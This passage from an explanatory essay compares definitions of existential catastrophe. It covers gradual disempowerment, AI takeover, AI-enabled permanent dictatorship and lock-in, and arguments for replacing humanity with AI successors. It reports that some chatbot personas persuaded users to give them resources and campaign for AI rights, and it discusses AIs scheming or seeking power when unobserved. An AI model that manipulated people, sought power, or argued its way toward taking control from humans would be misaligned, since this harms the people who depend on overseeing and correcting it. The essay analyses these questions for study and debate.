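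Kulveit's paper goes further and claims that humans would have lost an enormous amount of potential even if they stayed prosperous. Whether this is true depends on what happens to the resources that humans don't control. Suppose a free human future would be worth 100, value grows in proportion to resources, and humans end up with 1% of the resources and use it well. If the AIs use the other 99% as well as humans would have, the future is still worth 100. If they use it half as well, the total is

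1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5,

a loss just short of half. If they waste it, the future is worth 1. The humans are equally comfortable in all three cases, so their prosperity reveals almost nothing about how much potential has gone.

Duvenaud expects the future to lose value because competition favours whatever helps a being grow and spread. Sight and memory will probably survive in any future, but children's laughter and the family farm won't unless somebody protects them. He accepts, though, that there is nothing to worry about if the beings who win the competition are "pretty cool". He also says that the paper is about whether institutions will go on serving human interests, rather than about humans against AIs. His concern is therefore about value, even though the word "disempowerment" suggests it is about control.

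*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper seems to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run things much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a fair complaint about some of the paper's language, but delegation isn't permanent disempowerment in the sense of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* if people can take the decisions back. For example, a country that lets AI run its hospitals has not suffered an existential loss if it could train doctors again.

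### Verdicts on the two test cases

Indifferent AI takeover is an existential catastrophe under every definition. It meets a value-based definition because the AIs waste nearly all of the future's potential value, and an agent-based one because the few thousand humans left in a reserve control nothing. It would still meet both definitions if those people were happy.

Comfortable disempowerment divides the definitions, because the description doesn't specify what the AIs do with the rest of the universe.

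| | Value-based definition | Agent-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent AI takeover** | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Comfortable disempowerment, and AIs create a great deal of value elsewhere** | Not a catastrophe, unless human self-government is a large part of value | Catastrophe |
| **Comfortable disempowerment, and AIs waste everything else** | Catastrophe if value grows with resources | Catastrophe |

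The agent-based verdicts assume that people didn't choose to hand over control.

In the last row, human lives go well, so someone who cares mainly about that could accept a value-based definition and still deny that anything terrible has happened.

The word "potential" can hide how much these verdicts depend on what one considers valuable. A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter admits that this is only because humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth, killed almost everyone who disagreed with him, and kept AIs that obeyed him. Few people would call that fulfilment. If potential means the expected value of the future, the verdict depends on what the billionaire would do next.

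### Self-government as part of what is valuable

Someone who values human self-government for its own sake can defend Carlsmith's final premise without predicting what the AIs would do.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as a person's capacity to direct their own life, from their own motives and without external control. It argues that losing autonomy would be an existential risk because it would turn humans into something lesser, akin to slaves. A slave with a kind master may eat well and never be beaten, but their life still depends on what the master wants. People who are disempowered but comfortable are in a similar position, since their good lives last only as long as the AIs keep providing them.

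The paper is mostly about individual autonomy, which includes deciding what to believe and whom to love. People in comfortable disempowerment still decide these things, but they have lost a collective say over where their civilisation is going. A separate argument is needed to show why that loss matters. One possible argument is that a people, like a person, has an interest in making its own history. If AIs cured every disease and ended poverty, that would be wonderful, but it would not be humanity's achievement, as it would be if humans had done it themselves.

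The objection that most people have little control to lose applies here too, and Duvenaud himself thinks human control over states is already weak. A medieval peasant had no say in the direction of civilisation, but his hunger and disease seem much stronger reasons to pity him.

A more serious problem is that AIs could govern themselves. If self-government is valuable wherever it occurs, a flourishing AI civilisation contains a lot of it, and what humans have lost may be a tiny part of the total. The two definitions agree only if *human* self-government in particular matters a great deal.

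How much weight depends on the threshold and on how well the AIs do otherwise. Let *w* be the share of a free future's value that comes from human self-government, and let *r* be the fraction of the remaining value that survives under AI rule. If a free future was otherwise certain, the share of value lost is

1 − *r*(1 − *w*).

If the AIs preserve 80% of everything else, this loss exceeds a 50% threshold when *w* is more than 37.5%, and a 90% threshold when *w* is more than 87.5%. So a person can count self-government as a third of everything that matters without having to call this outcome an existential catastrophe.

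Defenders of a large *w* might say that it is reasonable to favor one's own kind, as it is to care more about one's own children. Duvenaud makes a similar appeal. When he first imagines some other race running the Earth in a thousand years, he isn't bothered. Then he thinks of his children and their descendants, and asks on which day somebody kills, starves or replaces them. He suspects that many people who feel relaxed about the distant future just haven't thought it through. This is a good reason to care about what happens to one's descendants, but in comfortable disempowerment nobody kills or starves them. It is less clear that the same feeling extends to their political power.

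The case for human control is also weaker when it means control over someone else. Wiblin imagines a future in which AIs have preferences and wellbeing, but most humans ignore this and exploit them forever. Someone who expected that might prefer the AIs to take over. Duvenaud answers that it would be a strange coincidence if giving up control were the best choice, since an AI civilisation might just as easily create mistreated servants of its own. Duvenaud may be right about the likely outcome. But keeping AIs in servitude isn't *self*-government, so people who value self-government have no reason to count losing the power to do it as a loss.

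### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement about Carlsmith's premise is over empirical questions: what goals AI systems would pursue once nobody could correct them, and whether those goals would survive competition with other AIs. Researchers could learn something by testing what AI systems do when they have a realistic chance to gain power and believe nobody is watching. Methods for reading an AI's goals directly from its internal workings would be better still, because they wouldn't depend on how it behaves during a test.

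The gradual version of the argument is easier to check against history. Countries that live off oil are an imperfect test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway isn't, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found oil. If strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, Kulveit and colleagues are probably too pessimistic. However, an oil state still needs some human soldiers and officials, which a fully automated state would not.

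*Who's in Charge?* also provides some direct evidence about individuals. It found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users then seemed to follow word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority over them. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the researchers aren't sure why. These results are a reason to watch how people use AI, but someone who lets a chatbot write a break-up message can still stop using it that way. The most direct evidence on the premise would come from studies tracking whether legislatures, courts and companies can still reverse decisions they have delegated to AI.

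Whether AIs are conscious may be partly an empirical matter too, although no one knows what observation would settle it.

Suppose everyone knew that AIs would run the galaxy forever, that they would be conscious and content, and that humans would live comfortably on Earth with no say in any of it. People could still disagree morally about whether the AIs' happiness counts as much as ours and how much human self-government is worth. Wiblin suggests that it matters whether objective moral truths exist, because if they do, AIs might do what is really good even if no human would have endorsed it. Duvenaud replies that this makes little practical difference, since by default the AIs wouldn't care about those truths.

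Carlsmith's 95% and the superforecasters' 40% each combine a judgement about what the AIs would do with a judgement about how good that would be. A forecaster who answered 40% might think that AIs would probably build something good, or that they would build something strange and that this would be fine. Asking about the two judgements separately would show which view the forecaster held.

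## Lock-in: when humans keep control and the future is still poor

Humans could keep AI systems perfectly obedient and still end up with a future worth very little. A dictator might use obedient AI to rule forever, or a free society might choose bad values and make them permanent. In the past, people living under a terrible regime could at least expect it to end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could allow a regime to last for millions of years. (Forethought is a research organisation that has published several of the main works on this subject.)

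### How a regime could become permanent

Regimes have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, supporters switched sides, or new technology changed what people believed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant regime could remove all these causes if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

The regime would first need a lasting record of its values. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its authors would have wanted. An AI could instead spend years learning what the founders wanted, and the regime could store that whole mind and consult it about new cases. Storage errors needn't build up. Suppose each copy of some piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, independently of the others. If the regime keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance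 of an error is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

and with five copies it is about 0.001%. The regime can then repair the faulty copy and start again.

An AI also has to keep learning about the world, which might change its goals. To guard against this, the regime could restart the original AI whenever a hard question came up and have it check the AIs then in charge. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A very cautious regime could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end philosophy.

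Finally, the regime has to survive its enemies. If it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else and watch people closely enough to stop any rebellion. The main remaining threats would be powerful aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

All of this assumes that people learn to give AI systems the goals they want. If they don't, but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and his co-authors think misaligned AIs could end up ruling the world. So learning to set AI systems' goals prevents an AI takeover but also makes permanent human rule possible.

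A regime wouldn't need the full technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can count on ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps add up to

10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years.

How long the regime lasts depends on whether its risk of falling shrinks over time. If the risk is 5% at every step, the regime has a 60% chance of surviving ten steps and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% but halves with each step, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

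There are reasons to doubt that anything could be this stable. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggests that new experiences could change the concepts an AI thinks with, and so its values. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting "persons" might come to apply the word to very different beings. Restarting the original AI would help only if it could understand the new situation without changing in the same way.

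Finnveden and his co-authors say they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could choose to give up growth and new technology. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and say little about whether anyone will attempt it.

The economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the term "value lock-in" covers two different processes. A lasting power might take over the world and forbid change, which would clearly leave someone in control. Or the values that spread best might win out through competition, in which case it is less clear that anyone would be in control.

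### Permanent human dictatorship

According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people most likely to seize power with AI are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could do so even in an established democracy. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might turn against them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that an automated army and civil service would remove this check.

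In the test case, a small group rules forever and life for most people is permanently grim. A value-based definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, unless the future already looked so poor that there was little value left to lose. It does so because life is grim rather than because a few people rule, so there might be no catastrophe if the rulers governed superbly.

The agent-based verdict still depends on whose control counts, but on neither version does it matter whether the rulers are cruel or kind.

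MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with AGI would probably differ from the one in the test case because most beings in it would be AIs that the regime designed to support it. Rulers could eventually choose the preferences of human children too. Such a regime would need little surveillance, since nobody would want to rebel. If happiness is all that matters, this future might be good. It is also a problem for the version of the agent-based definition that lets people hand control to heirs they choose, because these subjects would always sincerely choose the dictator's heirs.

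### Poor values fixed by free choice

Ord calls a civilisation locked into a terrible form an "unrecoverable dystopia". The EA Forum's entry on dystopia describes the three kinds he distinguishes, which differ in how many of the inhabitants want them. Only some of the inhabitants want an enforced dystopia, such as a dictatorship.

An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody in it wants. Scott Alexander imagines one with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. Humans hold every position of power, but none of them can change anything. An agent-based definition therefore has to specify whether control means holding those positions or being able to change society's course.

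In a desired dystopia, most people are content. Bostrom's example is a society that hands more and more of its activity to digital minds, which turn out not to be conscious. The society might be brilliant and busy, and its members might insist that their lives were worth living, but it would contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

Whether a contented society counts as a dystopia depends on what is valuable. The EA Forum entry notes that a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. The inhabitants would probably think they had reached utopia, but a world designed to maximize happiness could contain vastly more of it.

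A society can also lock in poor values without voting on them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a feedback loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that is worse than it could be for most or all of the groups, even if nobody seizes power or intends the outcome. The danger grows when a few highly connected people influence many others. Because this result comes from a mathematical model, it doesn't show how likely such an outcome is.

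The hardest case for an agent-based definition of existential catastrophe is one where people freely choose poor values and lock them in. Those people are still in control, and civilisation has developed as they wanted. A definition based only on whether humans are in control would not count this as a catastrophe.

Defenders of the control-based definition can count a bad lock-in as a catastrophe because later generations can't undo it, but then they have to count a good lock-in as one too. Suppose two societies each hold a free vote on their values and make the result permanent. One chooses well and gets a future worth 95, and the other chooses badly and gets a future worth 10. Their descendants have equally little power to change course, so under this version of the definition either both votes are catastrophes or neither is, although most people would say that only the second was a disaster.

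Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later generations would keep control but might never use it. If they never repealed a ban on settling space, for example, they would lose as much as if they had been unable to repeal it.

Ord uses "lock-in" for features of the future that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors instead say that a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. On their definition, the unrepealed ban could be locked in even though people remain free to repeal it. A value-based definition of existential catastrophe can count the resulting loss whichever definition of lock-in is used.

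A value-based definition has trouble with a society that was always likely to choose badly. Suppose a good choice leads to a future worth 100, a poor choice to one worth 10, and extinction to 0. If the society had only a 5% chance of choosing well, the expected value before the choice was 14.5. The poor choice loses only 31% of that, too little to count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%. So by this definition, a society almost certain to waste its future suffers no existential catastrophe when it does. The catastrophe would have to be an earlier event that made the poor choice so likely, and there may not have been one.

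### Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover

Someone who wants to prevent both human takeover and AI takeover still has to decide which to worry about more. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse.

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped people survive and reproduce, and that everyday life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. AI developers mostly try to reward good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI far more closely than any society monitors its members.

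However, the AIs that seize power may not be average ones. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AIs than about those of humans, and this could reverse the ranking. As an invented example, suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve for each group. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those scoring below −2 would seize power. Although AIs score higher overall, those that would seize power average about −3.6, which is worse than the average of about −2.4 for the people who would.

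Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AIs, because whether someone seizes power depends only partly on how good their goals are. More power would also help someone with excellent plans for the world. People hold back largely because they respect law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals.

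Selection also matters for humans, and Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be unusually self-obsessed. Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or a desire for revenge. But people often behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to. Davidson expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid enormous blunders that a human might make, though a human who listened to AI advisers could avoid them too.

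Davidson has doubts about his own argument. Developers may increasingly train AIs on tasks such as writing software, with automatic rewards for success. This could teach an AI to be efficient and avoid doing anything unnecessary, and it isn't clear what such an AI would do with a galaxy. He thinks it might waste large parts of the future but would probably still create a lot that people would recognise as valuable.

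Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. Evan Hubinger thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expects that training AIs more heavily on outcomes will make it hard. Davidson asked whether hard alignment would make a takeover worse or only more likely. It could plausibly do both, since a method that fails to make an AI cooperative may well fail to give it good goals too.

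Another commenter points to AIs that learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that learned to spot rulers instead of tumours in medical images. This shows that an AI may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. It is weaker evidence that AIs will have goals no human could understand, because people can easily understand the goal of finding a ruler.

The commenters also disagree about whether a human ruler would cause extinction. One argument is that almost no human wants everyone else dead, since even a tyrant usually wants other people to love or fear him, and things might improve as long as some people survive. One reply is that earlier conquerors needed followers, while a ruler with advanced AI could replace people with AIs that were funnier, friendlier and more obedient.

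A further objection is that human tyrants mostly care about what happens near them, so distant galaxies might be free and pleasant even if the ruler's own surroundings were horrible. If value grows with resources, most of the future's value could survive such a tyranny. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would have a use for every galaxy within reach.

None of these arguments settles whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse, but they are relevant if existential catastrophe is defined by lost value. If it is defined only by whether humans rule, every permanent AI takeover is a catastrophe and no human takeover is, regardless of what either ruler would do. If it is defined by whether nearly all humans keep control, both takeovers are catastrophes, and the definition gives no way to tell which is worse.

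This could matter in practice. Suppose a government can confine the most advanced AI to a single secure project. This would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a human takeover by 8. If only AI takeovers count, existential risk falls by 5 points. If both count, it rises by 3. To compare expected values, let a free future be worth 100 and a future under AI rule be worth 10. If a future under the human rulers would be worth 60, the change in expected value is

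0.05 × (100 − 10) − 0.08 × (100 − 60) = 4.5 − 3.2 = +1.3,

so the project is worthwhile. If human rule would be worth only 10, the result is 4.5 − 7.2 = −2.7, and the project does harm. The government can't tell whether to go ahead without some view about how bad human rule would be.

### Futures between the best and the worthless

A future worth 60 out of 100 fits poorly with Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb about avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule relies on the assumption that nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and argue against it. Their version also requires that nothing people do can move the future to somewhere between those extremes.

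Their split between existential and trajectory impact has a general form, which compares an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which a person simply wastes the time or money available. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. Measured from the value of a catastrophe, the action changes expected value by

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

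The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact. Someone following Maxipok considers only the first, and so would favour the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable.

That government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5%, so the case isn't an argument against world government in general. It does show that a threshold can hide a loss five times as large as the gain. Such losses can also add up. Fourteen successive losses of 5% leave

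0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

of the original value, although none of them comes close to an existential catastrophe by itself. An agent-based definition doesn't help, since humans run the world government.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any civilisation that is good enough may keep improving until it is nearly perfect. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

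A more careful version of this defence relies on future people being extremely rich. Suppose someone gets 100 ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves and *y* units from spending *y* on doing good. They will spend on themselves only until 100/*x* falls to 1, at *x* = 100. With a million to spend, they would devote 99.99% of it to doing good, even if they weren't especially generous. MacAskill and Assadi object that what people *think* is good may not be. They might spend the money on endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby.

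The next defence is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be, so that most decent futures come close to it. If a hundred billion wonderfully happy people lived in freedom and peace on an unspoiled Earth, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If bad futures can be far worse than good ones are good, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This defence would then be a poor basis for a rule that people should prevent extinction.

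Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than other likely uses. Nearly every future not devoted to it would then be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best *possible* experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Someone who prefers the first option presumably doesn't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than their own best moments. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, so we may be bad at imagining how good life could be.

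The best use of resources may be far better than the rest, but different groups might divide up space. If those who use resources well hold 30% of the star systems, the future has roughly 30% of its possible value, and people today might be able to raise or lower that share. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that with a vast number of groups, the differences between them would average out, so most futures would be about equally good. That would be true if the groups' values were independent, but an early decision that influenced all of them, such as a law about the rights of digital minds, would change the average.

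Maxipok could also be right because the effects of everything except extinction might fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in could make other effects last. They add that anyone who doubts this should aim only at keeping *some* civilisation going, and so has little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. As MacAskill points out, a takeover is bad for the long-term future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone willing to make that judgement can also ask which human-run futures would be worse than others.

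Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one bad recommendation doesn't refute it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, a definition of existential catastrophe that uses a threshold would still cover most harmful lock-ins, and the world government would be an unusual exception.

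Another commenter argues that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

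## Successors: when other beings take humanity's place

Human rule does not guarantee a good future and might not be necessary for one. Greaves asks why human extinction would be worse than the extinction of any other species, and gives two reasons. Humans have an unusually high capacity for wellbeing, and they are intelligent enough to develop technology that supports more people at a higher standard of living and might one day let them settle other planets. Neither reason depends on human biology, so she thinks another kind of being could take humanity's place without catastrophe. People might build it, or it might arise from mutations in a competing species. Someone with a special attachment to humans could accept both reasons and still regard the replacement as a disaster.

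More fundamentally, Greaves wants large numbers of beings with good lives to exist throughout the long future, whether or not the beings in charge are among them, so she allows for successors that feel nothing. But a good result then depends heavily on the successors' goals, because an unfeeling AI has to produce good lives for others, while conscious AIs might enjoy their own lives while pursuing almost anything.

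### The case for accepting successors

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should replace themselves with artificial minds. He assumes that people will be able to give these minds any morally relevant feature they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty.

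Shiller's moral premise is that we should care how well off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be. He infers this from cases such as damaging the climate for profit, which most people think is wrong. That decision changes who is later born, so those who suffer for it may owe their existence to it and can't complain that it left them worse off. If it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for a small gain to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make a small sacrifice to choose a better-off one. Artificial children could have much better lives than human ones, and the same resources would support more of them because they wouldn't need farmland.

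Shiller rejects force and suicide as ways to replace humanity with artificial beings. He suggests instead that each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial children for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having human children.

That freedom makes the plan hard to complete, because voluntary extinction requires nearly everyone to keep agreeing to it. Suppose 99% of people choose artificial children, but the other 1%, about 80 million people, and their descendants have enough human children for their numbers to grow by a quarter each generation. After 21 generations, or roughly 600 years, there will be more than 8 billion humans again.

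The argument also depends on scarcity, since Shiller is thinking about the resources of one planet. If the successors can settle other stars, they could easily spare the Earth, as Wiblin suggested. Shiller would also accept keeping a small number of humans for diversity. His reasoning is therefore a much stronger case for giving artificial minds most of the resources than for human extinction.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that humans could keep the solar system while AIs that are willing to change their values in response to moral arguments decide what happens elsewhere. Such AIs could be more virtuous, smarter and faster than people. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at moral philosophy, and don't want to lock in their current values. The AIs would also need to have done well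 at less important jobs, such as running a company. One way to hand over control would be to give AIs political rights, since they would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly every decision.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one based on the correct view, if there is one. Leaving humans in charge would probably lead to a future that nobody steers by any moral view. That future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best future.

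Suppose there is a 50% chance that humans hand control to successors and the future is then worth 100, and that the future is otherwise worth 1. Its expected value is 50.5. A permanent ban on handing over control would reduce that to 1, a loss of 98%. A value-based definition would therefore count the ban as the existential catastrophe, whereas an agent-based definition would count the handover as one.

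The ratios are very speculative, though, and the proposal needs a way to check that an AI is good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers. They could judge whether an AI argues well, but an AI might argue well for a false conclusion, and on the hardest questions the philosophers would have no known answers to check its conclusions against.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, has popularised the phrase "worthy successor". The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* is part of his interview series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The word "deserve" implies that an AI doesn't qualify just by being powerful enough to take over.

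In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett considers successors that nobody chose. He points out that an asteroid that wiped out humanity could leave a universe with no complex life, while AIs that did so would probably build a civilisation. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, therefore can't assume that human extinction would be equally bad in both cases.

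Barnett argues that AIs could enjoy pursuing goals that look pointless to us, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. He also doubts that humans would do much better by utilitarian standards. Most people don't strongly want to fill the universe with happy beings, and they often create conscious beings in order to eat them. Even if AIs obeyed humans, he expects people to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would then depend on what was cheapest, as it might if the AIs were in charge. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral.

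This conclusion may underestimate what a small minority could do. Suppose people in a human-run future devote 1% of their resources to creating good lives, and this produces 1,000 times as much value per unit as ordinary consumption. That 1% then creates about ten times as much value as the other 99%. Some AIs might have the same aim, and Barnett thinks they could even be more utilitarian than humans. So the comparison depends mainly on how many agents in each future want to create good lives for their own sake.

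### An illustration with uncertain consciousness

The description of flourishing AIs assumes that they are conscious. In practice, people would have to decide whether to hand over without knowing this.

As an illustration, suppose a free human future is otherwise certain and worth 100, and that extinction is worth 0. An AI civilisation is worth 90 if its members are moral patients and 0 if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that they are, replacing humans with these AIs loses a share of expected value equal to

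(100 − 90*p*) / 100 = 1 − 0.9*p*.

With a 50% threshold, the replacement is an existential catastrophe if *p* is below about 56%. With a 90% threshold, it is one only if *p* is below about 11%. Someone who puts *p* at 30% expects to lose 73% of the value, which is an existential catastrophe under the first threshold but not the second.

Greaves's point about unfeeling AIs changes the result slightly. If there is a 20% chance that AIs with no experiences would create an equally valuable population of other beings, expected value at *p* = 30% is

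90 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 39.6,

and the loss falls to about 60%.

How valuable the AIs' lives would be can matter more than the probability that they have any value. AIs might use resources so efficiently that their civilisation would be worth 500 if they were moral patients. A 30% chance of that is worth 150, more than the human future. But moral patients can also suffer, so their future could have negative value. With the original numbers, and ignoring the chance that unfeeling AIs create other beings, the 30% might consist of a 20% chance of a future worth 90 and a 10% chance of one worth −90. The expected value would then be only 9, a loss of 91%.

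Barnett gives reasons to think *p* is fairly high. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it is probably not a rare accident. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine might process it in the same way. The octopus is weaker evidence about AI than about other animals, because octopuses and humans both evolved with bodies they had to keep alive, while an AI might learn to do the same tasks in a very different way.

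Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value also has the uncomfortable consequence that the future can become worthless without any event counting as a catastrophe. Suppose people are 95% confident that their AI successors are conscious and hand over control. Expected value falls only from 100 to 85.5, so the handover is not an existential catastrophe. If the AIs feel nothing, the future is worthless, but there may be no later event that counts as a catastrophe either. A definition based on the value actually lost would count the handover as a catastrophe, although people might never find out that it was one.

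### What successors would care about

Consciousness isn't enough to make a future good. Human values have many parts, and leaving out one could ruin the result. A civilisation that valued pleasure but not variety might repeat the same pleasant experience for a billion years. People who think value is fragile in this way expect most possible successors to waste the future, even if those successors enjoy their lives.

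Barnett replies that AIs learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they will probably absorb human ideas about what is worth having. He accepts that an AI could understand those ideas without sharing them. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks people feel warmly about future AIs because they compare them to children. Christiano considers it just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that could spread through the universe pursuing some equivalent of profit.

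Together, the two comparisons show why sympathy is a poor guide to who should be in control, though neither settles what AIs will want. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment without deserving to run the galaxy, just as a sick person deserves care whether or not they would make a good president.

People may find those questions hard to separate when the AI is charming. Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, notes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Future systems will presumably be more persuasive. If they convince people to accept successors, that acceptance may reflect the systems' skill at persuasion more than the successors' merit.

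Kulveit also explains why "successionism", the view that AI should replace humanity, might spread even if it is false. People who build AI while believing that it could destroy humanity are in an uncomfortable position, and an ideology in which replacement is noble or inevitable lets them see themselves as heroes. This is a reason to be suspicious when the view appeals to someone at an AI company, but it doesn't refute Shiller's argument. Opponents of the view also have a motive for their position, since people like to believe that humans are irreplaceable.

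### Partiality towards humanity

Many people would object to replacement even if they were sure that the successors would flourish. Barnett calls one such view "human species preservationism", meaning concern for the species beyond concern for the people in it. He rejects it as speciesist and points out that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die in the meantime. But this example doesn't show that loyalty to the species is the problem, because someone without that loyalty might accept the same trade if they thought the successors would probably be worthless.

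Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias towards one's own race or sex. The comparison is most convincing once the AI successors exist, because humans might then keep resources at the expense of beings who could suffer as a result. It is less convincing before they are built. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't discriminated against anyone, and it is unclear why a species that decides not to build its replacement would have. To answer this objection, Shiller has to rely on his premise that we should choose the better-off population.

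One can also defend a place for humans without favouring them. On a view called group prioritarianism, extra wellbeing contributes less to the overall good when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Suppose AIs turn resources into wellbeing 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and humans receive a share *h* of all resources. If the good contributed by each group is the square root of its total wellbeing, the overall good is

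√(1000(1 − *h*)) + √*h*.

The total is highest when humans receive about 0.1% of the resources. Eliminating humans lowers it from 31.64 to 31.62, so complete replacement is worse on this view, but a loss of 0.05% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. A world with humans and no AIs scores only 1.

A formula that reduces the value of extra wellbeing more steeply protects humans better. If each group contributes the logarithm of its wellbeing, the best split gives each half, and a world without humans is infinitely bad. But a world without the AIs is also infinitely bad, so refusing to build them would be as bad as killing everyone, which hardly any opponent of replacement would accept.

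### Force, consent and the value of the outcome

Forced replacement and chosen handover lead to the same flourishing civilisation.

| | Forced replacement | Chosen handover |
|---|---|---|
| **Value-based, and AI lives count equally** | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| **Value-based, and most value requires humans to exist** | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Agent-based, and humans must keep control** | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
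| **Agent-based, and heirs humans choose may have control** | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

The verdicts in the first row follow from the size of the future, though they may seem callous. Suppose the AI civilisation contains a trillion lives per century for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ lives in all. Killing 8 billion people destroys less than a billionth of that number.

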